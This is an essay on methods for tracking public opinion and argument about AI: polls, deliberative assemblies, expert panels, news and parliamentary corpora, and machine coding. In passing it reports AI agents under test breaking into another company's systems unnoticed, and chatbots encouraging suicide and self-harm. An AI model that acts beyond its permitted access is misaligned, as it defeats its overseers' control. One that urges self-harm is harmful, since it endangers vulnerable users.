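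Frequent, small polls on general questions can make noise look like a trend. *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (Reuters, 2026) reported that the share of Americans who think AI is having a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, the highest since the question began in March. The September poll had 1,277 respondents. If August's was about the same size, the margin on the difference is 3.8 points before any weighting, so the "new high" could easily be noise. Cutting the margin to 3 points would take around 2,100 people in each wave, or 3,600 with Annenberg's design effect. For general questions, a large sample once or twice a year seems better than a small one every month. More specific questions, such as the one on data centres, need more frequent waves.

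### An event between two waves

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Reuters reported that neither company knew at first. The break-in should have been a good test of whether incidents change public opinion, but the timing of the surveys makes it hard to tell whether this one did.

Pew's annual survey had ended on 28 June, and Annenberg's closed on 19 July, probably too early for its respondents to have heard of the break-in. Quinnipiac University asked Americans in March and again in September whether AI would do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 53% expected more harm in September and 34% more good, little changed from March. Because the two polls were six months apart, they can't show whether the incident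 had no effect or whether opinion soured in August and recovered by the end of September.

Quinnipiac's question was also poorly suited to detecting alarm about AI, because someone can be alarmed by agents that break into companies and still expect AI to help with her shopping. In the September poll, 73% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned about future AI systems threatening human survival, but Quinnipiac reported no earlier figure for comparison.

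Monthly polling would have helped only a little. Between the August and September waves of the Reuters/Ipsos poll, a researcher left Anthropic over fears that AI could threaten humanity, and companies called for slower development. 69% of respondents said they had followed this news. To separate the effects of such events, a pollster would have to interview some people every day. With 100 interviews a day, there would be 700 respondents in the week before an event and 700 in the week after, and the margin of error on the difference would be about 5 points. That would be enough to detect a jump like the one on data centres, but not most smaller ones.

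### A round of the Global Dialogues

The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a non-profit organisation, runs Global Dialogues, a series that falls somewhere between a poll and a discussion. CIP's *How the World Lives with AI* describes seven rounds, held every other month, with more than 6,000 people in 70 countries.

For each round, CIP recruits about 1,000 people to take part online. They answer multiple-choice questions on the round's topic, some of which CIP repeats from earlier rounds, and open questions in their own words. In this type of collective dialogue, each participant then votes on a few of the answers that other people wrote. Nobody has time to vote on a thousand answers, so software estimates the missing votes from the choices of people who voted similarly. If 1,000 people each voted on ten answers, the software would have to estimate 99% of the million possible votes.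 The output is a set of percentages and a list of the answers that seem to have the widest support. CIP combines results into three indices, for usage, trust and perception, and publishes the data.

Participants can type in concerns that the designers never thought of, and others can endorse them, unlike in an ordinary poll. CIP calls this deliberation, but it is a borderline case because participants read one another's reasons without having to defend their own against a reply.

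In the 2025 rounds, 58% of participants trusted AI chatbots more than their elected representatives, and 37% agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than those representatives. Trust in chatbots was 55%, compared with about 34% for the companies that make them. On work, 28% thought AI would make good jobs more available and 55% thought it would make them less available. After talking to an AI, 44.5% reported feeling more certain of their beliefs and 4.8% less certain.

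CIP goes further than its data when it writes in a headline that one in three people believe their AI might be conscious. The underlying figure is that 36.3% have felt that an AI "truly understood their emotions or seemed conscious", and a person could agree with that because they felt understood, without having any view on consciousness.

CIP also describes its participants as a representative sample of the globe, which is hard to accept. People without internet access can't take part. Two-thirds of participants said they used AI for emotional support at least monthly, whereas Gottfried and colleagues found that 10% of US adults used chatbots for emotional support or advice at all. Americans may well do this less than people elsewhere, but a gap of that size suggests the sample leans heavily towards keen users of AI. Adding rounds does not fix this, because 6,000 people recruited in the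 same way will lean in the same direction as the first 1,000.

The sample is also too small to represent most countries individually. If 1,000 people were spread evenly over 70 countries, each country would have about 14, with a margin of error of 26 points. If CIP allocated them by population, India would get about 180 and many small countries would get none. The results are better read as the views of people with internet access in many countries, most of whom already use AI. They are still useful because few other series survey such people every two months.

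CIP's *A global snapshot of trust and AI* reports that the share of respondents who agreed that AI could make better decisions than government representatives rose slightly in each of three rounds between March and August 2025. With roughly 1,000 people per round, the margin of error on a difference between rounds is about 4.4 percentage points before weighting, so a slight rise could be due to chance.

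### Expert panels

Experts are harder to survey repeatedly because no complete list of them exists, and each partial list captures a different kind of expert. Katja Grace and colleagues at the research group AI Impacts ran one of the longest series, asking researchers who had published at leading AI conferences when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave this a 50% chance by 2060 in the 2022 survey, and by 2047 in the 2023 survey. The 2023 survey also included authors from more conferences and journals, so the wider sample could in principle explain some of the shift.

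Wording mattered even more. When the 2023 survey asked about every occupation instead of every task, the forecast date moved from 2047 to 2116, though the two questions describe nearly the same event. An observatory that recorded only "AI researchers expect human-level machines by 2047" would have left out the later date.

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) separately asks AI experts and the public to forecast specific milestones and rates of adoption. According to Stanford HAI's summary of 68 forecasts, experts consistently expected much faster progress than the public. On questions about AI capabilities, the public's view matched the experts' in only 9% of cases, and where the two differed, the public expected slower progress 71% of the time.

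Dated forecasts have an advantage over attitudes because they eventually turn out right or wrong. LEAP's experts expected 10% of US adults to use an AI companion daily by 2027 and 30% by 2040, while the public expected 20% by 2040. Gottfried and colleagues found that 4% used chatbots for companionship at any frequency in February 2026, so the 2027 forecast can soon be fairly tested.

The clearest comparison of attitudes comes from Pew, which put the same questions to 5,410 US adults and 1,013 US-based AI experts in 2024. Stanford HAI reproduces the shares who thought AI would have a positive impact over the next 20 years:

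| Area | Public | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Medical care | 44% | 84% |
| How people do their jobs | 23% | 73% |
| The economy | 21% | 69% |
| School education | 24% | 61% |
| The news people get | 10% | 18% |
| Personal relationships | 7% | 22% |
| Elections | 9% | 11% |

The public and Pew's experts are far apart on work and medicine but close together on elections and the news. Public ignorance may not explain the gap, because Pew's experts were people who had written or presented at AI conferences and whose work relates to AI. They were well informed about the technology but not necessarily about hospitals, schools or labour markets, and a nurse or a labour economist would have counted as a member of the public. Many of the experts also earn their living from AI.

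64% of the public and 39% of the experts expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over 20 years. Since 73% of the experts thought AI would improve how people do their jobs, some must have expected both. An expert who expects fewer but better jobs and a worker who expects to lose hers may agree on the facts and disagree about how much the loss matters. The survey does not distinguish this kind of disagreement from disagreement about the facts, although Pew also interviewed 30 of the experts at length.

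### Reasons, missing questions and improvised answers

Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), an Associated Press story on the September poll, quotes a truck driver in Minnesota who pictures driverless lorries on the motorway day and night. It also quotes a science teacher in Utah who is angry that the president opposes regulating AI companies. If both answered "too fast", the 64% figure doesn't show how different their reasons are.

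Some pollsters ask people for their reasons. Civiqs asked people who thought AI was unsafe to explain why in their own words. The main answers were that it produces inaccurate information, that bad actors can misuse it, and that nobody controls or regulates it enough. YouGov has tried AI-led interviews, using software to group the answers into topics and score each for sentiment and engagement. These interviews collect far more detail than multiple-choice questions, but the scores measure how people feel about a topic. An observatory would need to keep the transcripts to find out what people argued.

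Closed questions also lag behind events, because a survey can measure a change in opinion only if it asked about the subject before the change. Annenberg could measure the jump in opposition to data centres only because it had asked about them in the spring. It had also asked how worried people were about losing their job or hours to AI, but it left that question out of the summer wave. One remedy is to put the same open question, such as "what worries you most about AI, if anything?", into every wave. The answers would be tedious to code, but they could show a concern emerging before anyone had written a closed question about it.

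The hardest problem is that people answer questions they have never considered. In the March results of Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), 34% of Americans said they knew "just some" about AI and 19% said "hardly anything". Six months later, only about 2% of respondents had no answer when Quinnipiac asked how concerned they were about AI threatening human survival. Some of those who answered must have formed their opinion during the interview.

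Annenberg's panel gives a rough idea of how common this is. The share of people expecting AI to have a negative impact on the country changed by only 2.4 points between the two waves, but the correlation between individuals' first and second answers was 0.64, where 1 would mean that people's answers kept exactly the same pattern. Many people therefore gave a different answer the second time, and their changes almost cancelled out. Some will have had good reasons to change their minds in the four months between waves, while others were probably improvising both times. A survey that records only the answers cannot distinguish between these groups. Mini-publics reduce the problem by giving citizens evidence and time before asking for their views, but they involve far fewer people.

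## Recording arguments in assemblies, news and online debate

Researchers who study arguments have to start from what people said or wrote, whereas pollsters fix the possible answers before asking a question. The researchers work out who is speaking, to whom, which concern the speaker raises, what reason they give and what remedy they want. They call this sorting "coding" and write down its rules in a codebook.

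*From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) quotes two 2023 speeches from the British Parliament that contain the kind of arguments an observatory might record. Damian Collins argued that companies should have to demonstrate that their systems are safe, so that the burden does not fall only on users to prove harm. Lord Clement-Jones complained that the government's plan for AI would amount to "toothless exhortation" by existing regulators.

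| | Damian Collins | Lord Clement-Jones |
|---|---|---|
| **Speaker** | Conservative MP | Liberal Democrat peer who chaired the Lords committee on AI |
| **Audience** | House of Commons | House of Lords |
| **Concern** | People harmed by an AI system may have to prove it themselves | AI will go unregulated wherever no regulator exists |
| **Reason** | not stated | The plan relies on existing regulators urging companies to follow principles |
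| **Remedy** | Companies must demonstrate safety | not stated |

Collins probably thinks that companies know their systems better than users do, but he doesn't say so in the passage, so a coder who fills in that reason is recording a guess. The result also depends on how much text the coder treats as one unit, because Lord Clement-Jones may have proposed a remedy elsewhere in his speech. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) divides six US Senate hearings on AI into passages of about three lines, while *Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026) codes whole parliamentary speeches. Short passages can separate a reason from its remedy, and long ones can mix several arguments.

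### What registers of assemblies store

Citizens' assemblies ought to be the easiest debates to code, because participants come to exchange reasons and organisers could record every reason given. But the existing registers mostly store facts about the event. Participedia, a crowdsourced library of public participation around the world, describes how organisers recruited people and what those people did. The OECD's database of deliberative processes covers those that a public authority commissioned and that picked participants by lot, with details such as the country, topic and number of participants. Researchers could search either for assemblies on AI, but to learn what the members argued they would have to find each assembly's report, which usually contains only what the members agreed on.

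*Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) presents a more specialised atlas of 131 projects in which affected people had some documented influence over an AI system. It records each project's location and lead organisation, who took part and how, and which stage of the system's development they could influence. People most often helped to define the problem (85 projects) or took part in governance (72), and rarely had a say in developing the model (9).

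Other registers should copy some of its features. Every record has an evidence grade (98 As, 8 Bs and 25 Cs), and readers can dispute or comment on a record without overwriting the original. Mushkani publishes the data in fixed, archived releases, which matters because the sources are spread over 107 web domains whose owners may change or delete the pages.

Mushkani searched mainly in English and German, and the United States, Britain, Canada and Kenya account for 71 of the 131 projects. Only 29 records have an end date, so it is hard to tell which projects have stopped. If strictly applied, the definition also excludes citizens' assemblies that debate a national AI law without shaping a particular system, although these are the assemblies most relevant to an observatory of deliberation.

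### Tracing ideas through an assembly

In *An AI-Powered Framework for Analyzing Collective Idea Evolution in Deliberative Assemblies*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2025) studied how ideas in an assembly become recommendations or disappear. They found no existing datasets of assemblies, so they held their own. Nineteen MIT undergraduates met for three days to discuss campus sustainability, each wearing a microphone. Software turned more than 40 hours of recordings into 34 transcripts with 6,300 speaker turns. The students drafted 29 recommendations and sent MIT's sustainability office the 16 that at least 80% of the group supported.

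A language model extracted 488 suggestions from the transcripts. Another model converted every suggestion and recommendation into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings got similar numbers. The researchers used these numbers to calculate how far each suggestion was from the final recommendations, and they read the 100 most distant. Of these, 54 were concrete proposals, and the researchers judged that 13 were practical, different from anything in the recommendations, and overlooked. Most of the rest overlapped with a recommendation or expressed a general priority, which the researchers take as a sign of healthy deliberation.

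The researchers examined only 100 of the 488 ideas, so more than the 13 they found may have dropped out. They also could not establish why those 13 did. In a transcript, an idea the group forgot because everyone was tired looks much like one it silently rejected.

The figures on the model's accuracy also need careful reading. The researchers report that the model missed almost no suggestions, and that a later version of their instructions produced 90% fewer false ones than an earlier version. The 90% reduction does not show how many false suggestions remain, and it comes from another language model's analysis of three conversations, which the researchers then looked over. They checked for missed suggestions by reading sessions in which the students were drafting recommendations, where suggestions are presumably easiest to spot.

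The most useful part for an observatory is probably the "delegate profile", which collects everything one person said about a proposal, in order. On the second day, one student voted for MIT to sell its fossil fuel investments. On the third day, an expert explained that these were a tiny part of the endowment. The student told the group that this had "flipped my perspective", and then voted neutral. Six others withdrew their support. Three said that their opinion had changed, and three that the assembly's guiding question had affected their vote. Support for the proposal fell below 80%, and it never reached the sustainability office, whose staff could easily conclude that the students didn't care about it.

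The proposal had also gained a five-year deadline between the two votes, so some students may have been reacting to that. But the record shows a position, a reason, a reply and a change of mind in order, which a poll or a list of recommendations cannot do. Recording this required a microphone on every person. Privacy rules also prevent the researchers from releasing all the transcripts, so outsiders cannot recode them. An observatory would have to agree with participants beforehand on who may read what they say.

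Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest using their software during an assembly to remind delegates of good ideas they are about to lose. Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues (2026) would be wary of this, because they argue in *Deliberative Muscles & AI* that assemblies exercise people's capacity to deliberate and that too much automation could remove the friction that makes the exercise worthwhile. An observatory can avoid this risk by analysing the transcripts afterwards.

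### Scoring the quality of discussion

Some political scientists try to measure how well people deliberate. Their best-known instrument is the Discourse Quality Index, which Marco Steenbergen, Jürg Steiner and two colleagues published in 2003 and designed with parliamentary debates in mind. A coder looks for each part of a speech that contains a demand, meaning a proposal about what should or should not happen, and scores it on several scales. On the scale for justification, the scores are:

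- 0 for a demand without a reason
- 1 for a reason that the speaker doesn't connect to the demand
- 2 for one complete justification
- 3 for two or more.

Other scales cover whether the speaker was interrupted, whether she appealed to the common good or one group's interests, how she treated other groups and their objections, and whether she offered a compromise.

Critics object that the index measures the form of an argument. A speaker can score 3 with two well-formed justifications that are both false, and the coder cannot tell whether the speaker believes either. The combined score also hides whether a speech was polite but empty or rude but well reasoned. The index works poorly for people who argue by describing what happened to them, a complaint Lynn Sanders made about deliberation in general. If a nurse tells a hearing that the hospital's software sent home a patient who died the next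 day, the coder has nothing to score because she has made no explicit demand.

An observatory can use the scale for objections without calculating a total score. The scale records whether a speaker ignored an objection, belittled it or took it seriously, which helps distinguish an exchange of reasons from a series of speeches. Researchers have also tried to automate such scoring. *Machine Learning for Enhancing Deliberation in Online Political Discussions and Participatory Processes* (2025) cites a 2021 paper by Eleonore Fournier-Tombs and Michael MacKenzie on predicting deliberative quality by machine. A model trained on human scores would presumably reproduce any bias towards formal speech in those scores.

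### AI in newspapers, parliaments and tweets

Most public argument about AI happens without an organiser, so researchers have to collect it from archives. One of the longest studies, by Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz, covers the *New York Times* from 1986 to 2016. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) summarises its findings as a shift from optimistic to more critical coverage. In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) say the same study found growing concern about losing control of AI, but also growing hope for its use in healthcare. The two summaries give quite different impressions, which is a good reason to track each concern and hope separately instead of relying on overall tone.

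Anthis and colleagues collected 371,312 English-language newspaper articles from January 2018 to June 2024 and about 1.4 million tweets from verified accounts. Their software grouped words that appear in similar contexts into topics, and they used the topics to structure 57 interviews with AI professionals in 2021 and 2023. They identified three main debates: whether AI's abilities come from deliberate design or emerge from scale, whether an AI system is a tool or something like a mind, and whether to slow AI development down or speed it up.

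The software could find the topics, but much of the reasoning came from the interviews. For most of the analysis, the researchers kept only the text within two sentences of a search term such as "chatbot", about 84 words of an average 789-word article. This keeps the topics focused on AI, but a journalist may well give the reason for a claim several paragraphs later.

The tweets end on 20 April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT's release, because that was the last date available before Twitter closed the interface that researchers used. The newspaper series continues for another 14 months, but without tweets from that period, Anthis and colleagues cannot compare how the press and Twitter users argued as AI spread into ordinary life. An observatory that depended on one platform would risk losing access in the same way every year. Parliamentary records are safer, because a parliament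 is unlikely to stop publishing its debates.

Newspapers have habits that have nothing to do with AI. Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, compared English-language outlets in North America, China, India and the Middle East between January 2022 and September 2024. They had two language models extract the "moral" of each of 8,924 articles about AI. North American articles were more often about risk, greed and bias, and less often about progress or cooperation. However, the researchers also analysed 4,000 articles that had come up in the same search but were not mainly about AI. Their model estimates how likely an article was to be negative:

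| | North America | Other regions |
|---|---|---|
| **Articles about AI** | 33.1% | 12.8–14.7% |
| **Comparison articles** | 40.8% | 14.9–24.5% |

North American journalists were gloomier in general, though slightly less gloomy about AI than about other subjects. North American articles were 15.1 percentage points more likely to have a cautionary moral, but the gap shrank to 5.0 points after the researchers adjusted for each article's tone. This adjustment may go too far, since an article about the dangers of AI is negative partly because of its subject. Even so, an observatory that reported "rising alarm" in American newspapers without a comparison group could be measuring their general mood rather than their view of AI.

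Chueri and Törnberg studied 1.5 million speeches in 33 parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. The share of speeches that might concern AI rose from 1.06% to 1.70%, and the share of those speeches connected to work rose from 18.0% to 33.8%. The researchers coded whether a speaker described AI as a threat or an opportunity for workers, and what remedy the speaker proposed. Support for and investment in AI made up 55.2% of the remedies, regulation or restriction 21.8%, training 20.6%, and compensation for people who lose out 2.3%. Earlier researchers had expected automation to create demands for compensation, but Chueri and Törnberg predicted that compensation would be less prominent than investment or regulation.

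Party families differed only modestly in how much they talked about AI and work, but a great deal in what they said. Among speeches that took a clear position, about nine in ten from the radical left described AI as a threat to workers, while 80% to 86% of those from conservative, liberal, Christian-democratic and radical-right parties described it as an opportunity. A tracker that measured only how often parties discussed the topic would have missed nearly all of this disagreement. The American speeches leaned strongly towards opportunity, although in a 2024 Pew survey 64% of the US public expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. The study doesn't record who was answering whom, so it shows the positions in the debate better than the exchanges between speakers.

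Some text in parliamentary archives now comes from chatbots. In *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026) trained software on texts from before ChatGPT and on machine-written versions of them. The software flagged at least one paragraph in 15.5% of British written statements from early 2026 and in 9.4% of Swedish motions from the 2025–26 session. It also flagged 2.4% of British statements from 2021 and 1.0% of Swedish motions from the 2021–22 session, which must be false alarms because such tools were not yet widely available. Subtracting these rates leaves roughly 13% for Britain and 8% for Sweden. None of the texts disclosed any use of AI.

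Drafting statements with chatbots may not matter much for recording who holds which position, because politicians have long used speechwriters and a minister is answerable for a statement whoever drafted it. It matters more for tracing influence. If many politicians use the same few chatbots, two of them may give the same reason in the same words without either having read the other.

### Checking and correcting a machine coder

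Chueri and Törnberg used keyword lists in many languages to search 1.5 million speeches, too many for most research teams to code by hand. The search found 19,411 candidates, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro then picked out 5,317 about AI and work and coded them. The model received each speech in its original language, without the speaker's party or the researchers' hypotheses.

To check the model, the lead human coder also coded 538 speeches. The model agreed with the coder on whether a speech was relevant 97.8% of the time, an agreement score of 0.95. A second person coded 190 deliberately difficult speeches, and agreement on these fell to 85.8%, or 0.68. The checks don't cover speeches that the keywords missed, such as one in which an MP complains about "the app that decides who gets a shift". And 538 speeches spread evenly over 33 parliaments would be about 16 each, too few to tell whether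 the model is worse at Estonian than at English.

Even a machine coder with few errors can produce a wrong percentage if its errors run mostly in one direction. Suppose a model finds a concern in 30% of 10,000 newspaper articles. Researchers draw 500 of the articles at random and code them by hand. In 35 of them (7%) the model reported the concern and the human coders did not find it. In 15 (3%) the model missed it. The correction is simple:

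corrected share = *m* − *a* + *b* = 30% − 7% + 3% = 26%

Here *m* is the share that the model found, *a* is the share of false positives and *b* the share of false negatives, both as a fraction of all 500 hand-coded articles. The margin of error is

margin = 1.96 × √( *m*(1 − *m*)/*N* + [ *a* + *b* − (*a* − *b*)² ]/*n* )

where *N* is the 10,000 articles and *n* the 500. The first term comes to 0.000021 and the second to 0.000197, so the margin is 2.9 points and the true share is probably between 23% and 29%. An analyst who trusted the model and used only the first term would report 30%, plus or minus 0.9, which is very precise and wrong.

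The model saves some work. Without it, the 500 hand-coded articles would give a margin of 3.8 points, and the researchers would have to code almost 400 more to reach 2.9.

The 500 articles must be a random sample. A set of difficult cases, like Chueri and Törnberg's 190, is good for finding weaknesses in a codebook but would exaggerate the errors in this calculation. But random sampling works badly for rare concerns. If 50 of the 10,000 articles mention a concern, a sample of 500 will contain about two or three of them, too few to estimate how many the model missed. Every new concern is rare at first, and an observatory needs to date its first appearance to measure lead time. Coders would do better to read extra articles that the model flagged or nearly flagged, and weight the results to correct for the uneven sample.

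Companies also replace their models. Suppose that a year later the share of articles raising the concern is still 26%, but the researchers are using a newer model with 3% false positives and 6% false negatives. It will find the concern in 23% of articles, so an uncorrected chart will show a false drop from 30% to 23%.

Piper and Pearman's study gives some evidence that the choice of model matters. Human raters judged 96% of GPT-4o's keywords and 82% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's to be at least moderately relevant. Yet the two models' ten top-ranked keywords had a similarity of only 0.32, where 1 means identical. A series that switched from one model to the other halfway would therefore be hard to interpret.

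Chueri and Törnberg state which model version they used and when they ran it, 6 and 7 July 2026. All researchers should do this, but this version was a preview, and companies tend to withdraw previews. The better safeguard is to keep the hand-coded articles and run every new model on them and on the older archive before adding its results to the series. Coders would still need to read a new sample each year because journalists' vocabulary also changes. Changes to the codebook over the years cause further problems.

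### Invented journalists

Hand-coding doesn't help with planted articles, because a human coder would treat an article by an invented journalist like any other. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that it had banned accounts behind an Iranian operation that used seven invented journalists. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the operators placed or republished nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets between July 2025 and October 2026. They used ChatGPT to improve the articles and to write pitches to editors. Their social media comments attracted little attention, but one of the outlets had nearly 2 million Facebook followers.

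Although the articles were mainly about the war between the United States and Iran, the same method could be used for articles about AI. A hundred planted articles would barely affect a count of all AI news, but they would make up a third of the apparent coverage of a concern that only 200 genuine articles raise. They could also make the concern appear to have started earlier than it did.

Outlets have handled the articles differently. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), the Middle East Monitor published at least 21 articles by four of the invented authors and has since taken down their author pages. Posts by another persona are still up in the community section of the American site Daily Kos. Taking down an author page may stop readers from trusting the author, but it also makes it harder for researchers to identify the fake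 articles later.

Some cases are hard to classify as simply real or fake. A Russian operation ran a research centre in Latin America whose local staff apparently did not know who was behind it and did their research in good faith. A coder would need to record both the researcher and the operator as speakers. OpenAI has also described a Russian campaign to promote a self-described expert community whose website contained copied and misattributed academic work. The OECD's monitor, which is built from news reports, lists that campaign as an incident in *OpenAI Blocks Russian ChatGPT Accounts Used for Disinformation Campaign* (2026).

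Politicians may respond to staged events. Russian operators said they had impersonated a Peruvian education authority and tricked schools into holding activities about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement killed Poles. NPR reports that a Polish news story about one school event led a far-right member of the European Parliament to suggest barring Bandera's supporters from the country. An observatory following this story would have recorded a concern, a news report and a politician's response, none of which showed that the event resulted from a trick.

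An observatory should keep planted articles in its archive, because people read them and some may have replied. It should mark each one with the date and source of the finding that it was planted, and publish its counts both with and without these articles. The marks will be incomplete. In the Iranian case the evidence came from OpenAI, which can see only the accounts on its own service and did not name the outlets, so journalists had to identify them.

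## Joining separate records into one history

Each kind of tracker records only part of the debate about AI.

| Tracker | Attention | Opinion | Argument | Decision | Detects late or never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Incident databases** | Yes, for harms in the press | No | Some warnings, few replies | Rarely | Private harms come late, often through a lawsuit; slow, lawful harms may never appear |
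| **Policy trackers** | No | No | No | Yes | Enforcement comes late; reasons and informal pressure never appear |
| **Consultation archives** | Number of comments, which people can fake | No | Yes | Some official replies | Nothing appears before a government asks; people who don't write in never do |
| **Horizon scans and technology assessments** | Yes, in research | Experts' ratings | Sometimes | No | Company research comes late; rejected signals usually leave no trace |
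| **Repeated surveys** | No | Yes | Rarely | No | A concern appears only once a pollster writes a question about it |
| **Citizens' assemblies** | No | Votes | Yes, if transcripts survive | Recommendations | Nothing appears before an organiser picks the subject; dropped ideas rarely reach the final report |
| **News and parliamentary archives** | Yes | No | Yes | Votes and announcements | Workplace complaints come late; private conversations never appear |
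| **Court records** | No | No | Yes, from both sides | Yes | Cases come long after the harm; harms that nobody sues over never appear |

Press coverage of an issue starts earlier than consultations and court cases but contains much less reasoning. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) argues, drawing on the OECD's study of media reports, that this coverage can give early warning of issues that are shaping policy agendas, even though it doesn't fully measure harm.

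An observatory that linked these sources could show when a concern first appeared, who raised it, who took it up afterwards, whether the reasons given for it changed, and whether anyone in power replied. It could also list the concerns that people stopped raising without getting an answer. At present, a nurse's complaint at a hearing and a newspaper column repeating it are in separate archives with no link between them, and if no bill follows, a policy tracker has nothing to connect them to.

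### Building the record

The basic unit would be a statement, in which one person or organisation takes a position on one concern on one date. In March 2023 the Belgian newspaper La Libre reported that a man with severe anxiety about climate change had killed himself after six weeks of conversations with Eliza, a chatbot on an app made by the company Chai. As AI Incident Database's *Incident 505* shows, Belgium's state secretary for digitalisation, Mathieu Michel, called the case "a serious precedent that must be taken very seriously". An observatory might store his statement like this:

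| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| **Date of the event** | The man's death; exact day uncertain |
| **Date of the statement** | Late March 2023 |
| **Date added** | The day the observatory saved the report |
| **Source** | Saved copy of La Libre (French); second link to Belga News Agency (English) |
| **Speaker** | Mathieu Michel, state secretary for digitalisation |
| **Forum** | Newspaper |
| **Concern** | Chatbots encourage self-harm |
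| **Reason** | The death sets a serious precedent |
| **Remedy** | Better protection for users; no details |
| **Coder and codebook** | Name of the person or model, with version numbers |

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes that the European Commission's framework for incident reports separates the start of an incident, its end and its detection, and raises the question of how reports should express uncertainty about dates. An event can happen months before it becomes widely known. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide on 28 February 2024 after becoming attached to a chatbot on Character.AI, a service that lets people talk to fictional characters. *Incident 826* in the AI Incident Database uses that date. His mother sued on 22 October 2024, and the press then covered the case. Debate about the case could hardly have started before then, so an observatory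 should count lead time from publication and use the date of the event to measure how long the harm went unnoticed. For uncertain dates, it could store the earliest and latest possible day.

The next problem is duplicate records. The AI Incident Database has one main record of Setzer's death, with 38 reports attached. The OECD's monitor has several entries that cover it: *AI Companions Linked to Teen's Suicide Raise Mental Health Concerns* (2024), *AI Chatbot Incident Spurs Calls for App Store Accountability* (2025) and *AI Chatbot Conversations Linked to Teen Suicide in the US* (2025). Merging them would create a new error, because the last entry also covers the death of a 16-year-old. The safer design keeps every report and lets each one link to several events. Mushkani's atlas of participatory AI projects has one main record for each project, with its alternative links, and a log of the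 reason for every edit. A similar log would let someone undo a wrong merge.

Sources also contradict each other. A Brussels Times headline said that the Belgian man had talked to ChatGPT. The machine-written summary in OECD's *Belgian Man Dies by Suicide After AI Chatbot Encourages Self-Sacrifice* (2023) says that the chatbot, Eliza, ran on GPT-J, a different model, but the explanation below it calls the chatbot "ChatGPT-based". An observatory should keep each source's version and mark the one it accepts. Otherwise, a search for complaints about OpenAI's products would return a case about another company's product.

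Matching concerns is harder than matching events. The seven reports in the AI Incident Database's Belgian record are in French, Dutch and English, and the database supplies machine translations. Software that compares texts by meaning can suggest matches across languages for a person to accept or reject. That person needs a rule, such as treating two statements as the same concern if the same harm comes about in the same way, regardless of the victim or the remedy the speaker wants. In 2025 the American Psychological Association (APA) warned US regulators about chatbots on Character.AI that allegedly posed as licensed therapists and encouraged harmful behaviour. Under this rule, the warning contains two concerns, impersonation and encouragement of harm. The AI Incident Database stores it as a single incident, with an editor's note pointing to the two lawsuits it draws on. An observatory could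 store the two concerns under a broader heading, so that analysts can count them separately or together.

An observatory that links a concern to a later decision should grade how strong the evidence for the link is. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) codes how companies responded to recorded incidents. One of its records concerns a study in which ChatGPT gave detailed instructions on drug use and eating disorders to users posing as vulnerable teenagers. The same news article reports that OpenAI would have ChatGPT help users reflect on personal problems instead of answering directly, and would remind them to take breaks. A careless coder would have credited the study for these changes, but the article presents them as a response to wider criticism. The strongest grade should require the decision-maker to name the concern or the case, and the weakest should cover links based only on timing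 and subject.

Finally, the observatory would publish frozen copies. Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 US states, but the page's description for search engines still gives the older figure of nearly 100. Without a saved copy, nobody can check which bills made up the earlier count. Mushkani's archived releases also include the version of the coding scheme and a list of the files, so others can reproduce the published counts.

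### Changing the codebook

In October 2020 the French health company Nabla tested GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, on medical tasks. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, a mock patient asked whether he should kill himself and the model replied, "I think you should." The database has since reclassified the record, *Incident 287*, from an incident to an "issue" because it does not meet the current criteria. The editors kept the record and explained the change, which is good practice. But anyone who counts only incidents will now miss the earliest warning in this debate.

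An observatory will have to change its own rules too, since a codebook from 2020 would have had no category for AI companions. It can keep the series intact by coding a sample of texts under both versions. Suppose the old code was "chatbots harm mental health", and the new one adds emotional dependence but drops general complaints about screen time. In the year of the change, coders apply both codes to 400 randomly chosen articles:

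| | New code: yes | New code: no |
|---|---|---|
| **Old code: yes** | 60 | 12 |
| **Old code: no** | 28 | 300 |

The concern appears in 72 of the 400 articles (18%) under the old code and in 88 (22%) under the new one. If it appears in 25% of articles under the new code the following year, a chart that simply joined the two series would show a rise of seven points, four of them caused by the change of codebook. The sample is also too small to measure the gap between the codes well. The codes disagree on 40 articles, so the margin of error is about three points either way, and halving it would take 1,600 articles.

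Converting figures from older years is riskier. Suppose coders using the old code found the concern in 10% of articles in 2023. The new figure would be 14% if the new code always adds four points, 12% if it always adds 22% more articles, and 16% if the changes in the table occur at the same rates. None of these assumptions is safe, because articles about dependence on chatbots were probably much rarer in 2023. Coders should therefore also apply both versions to a sample from each of several earlier years. They should never change the codebook and the software that applies it at the same time, because nobody could then tell which change moved the figures.

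### Measuring what happens to a concern

An observatory could describe the career of a concern by its lead time (how long the first decision took), its uptake (acceptance, partial acceptance or reasoned refusal) and two further measures:

- **Persistence** is the share of months since the concern first appeared in which somebody raised it.
- **Breadth** is the number of different kinds of forum, such as courts, newspapers and parliaments, in which people raised it during a given year. Reprints of the same article count once.

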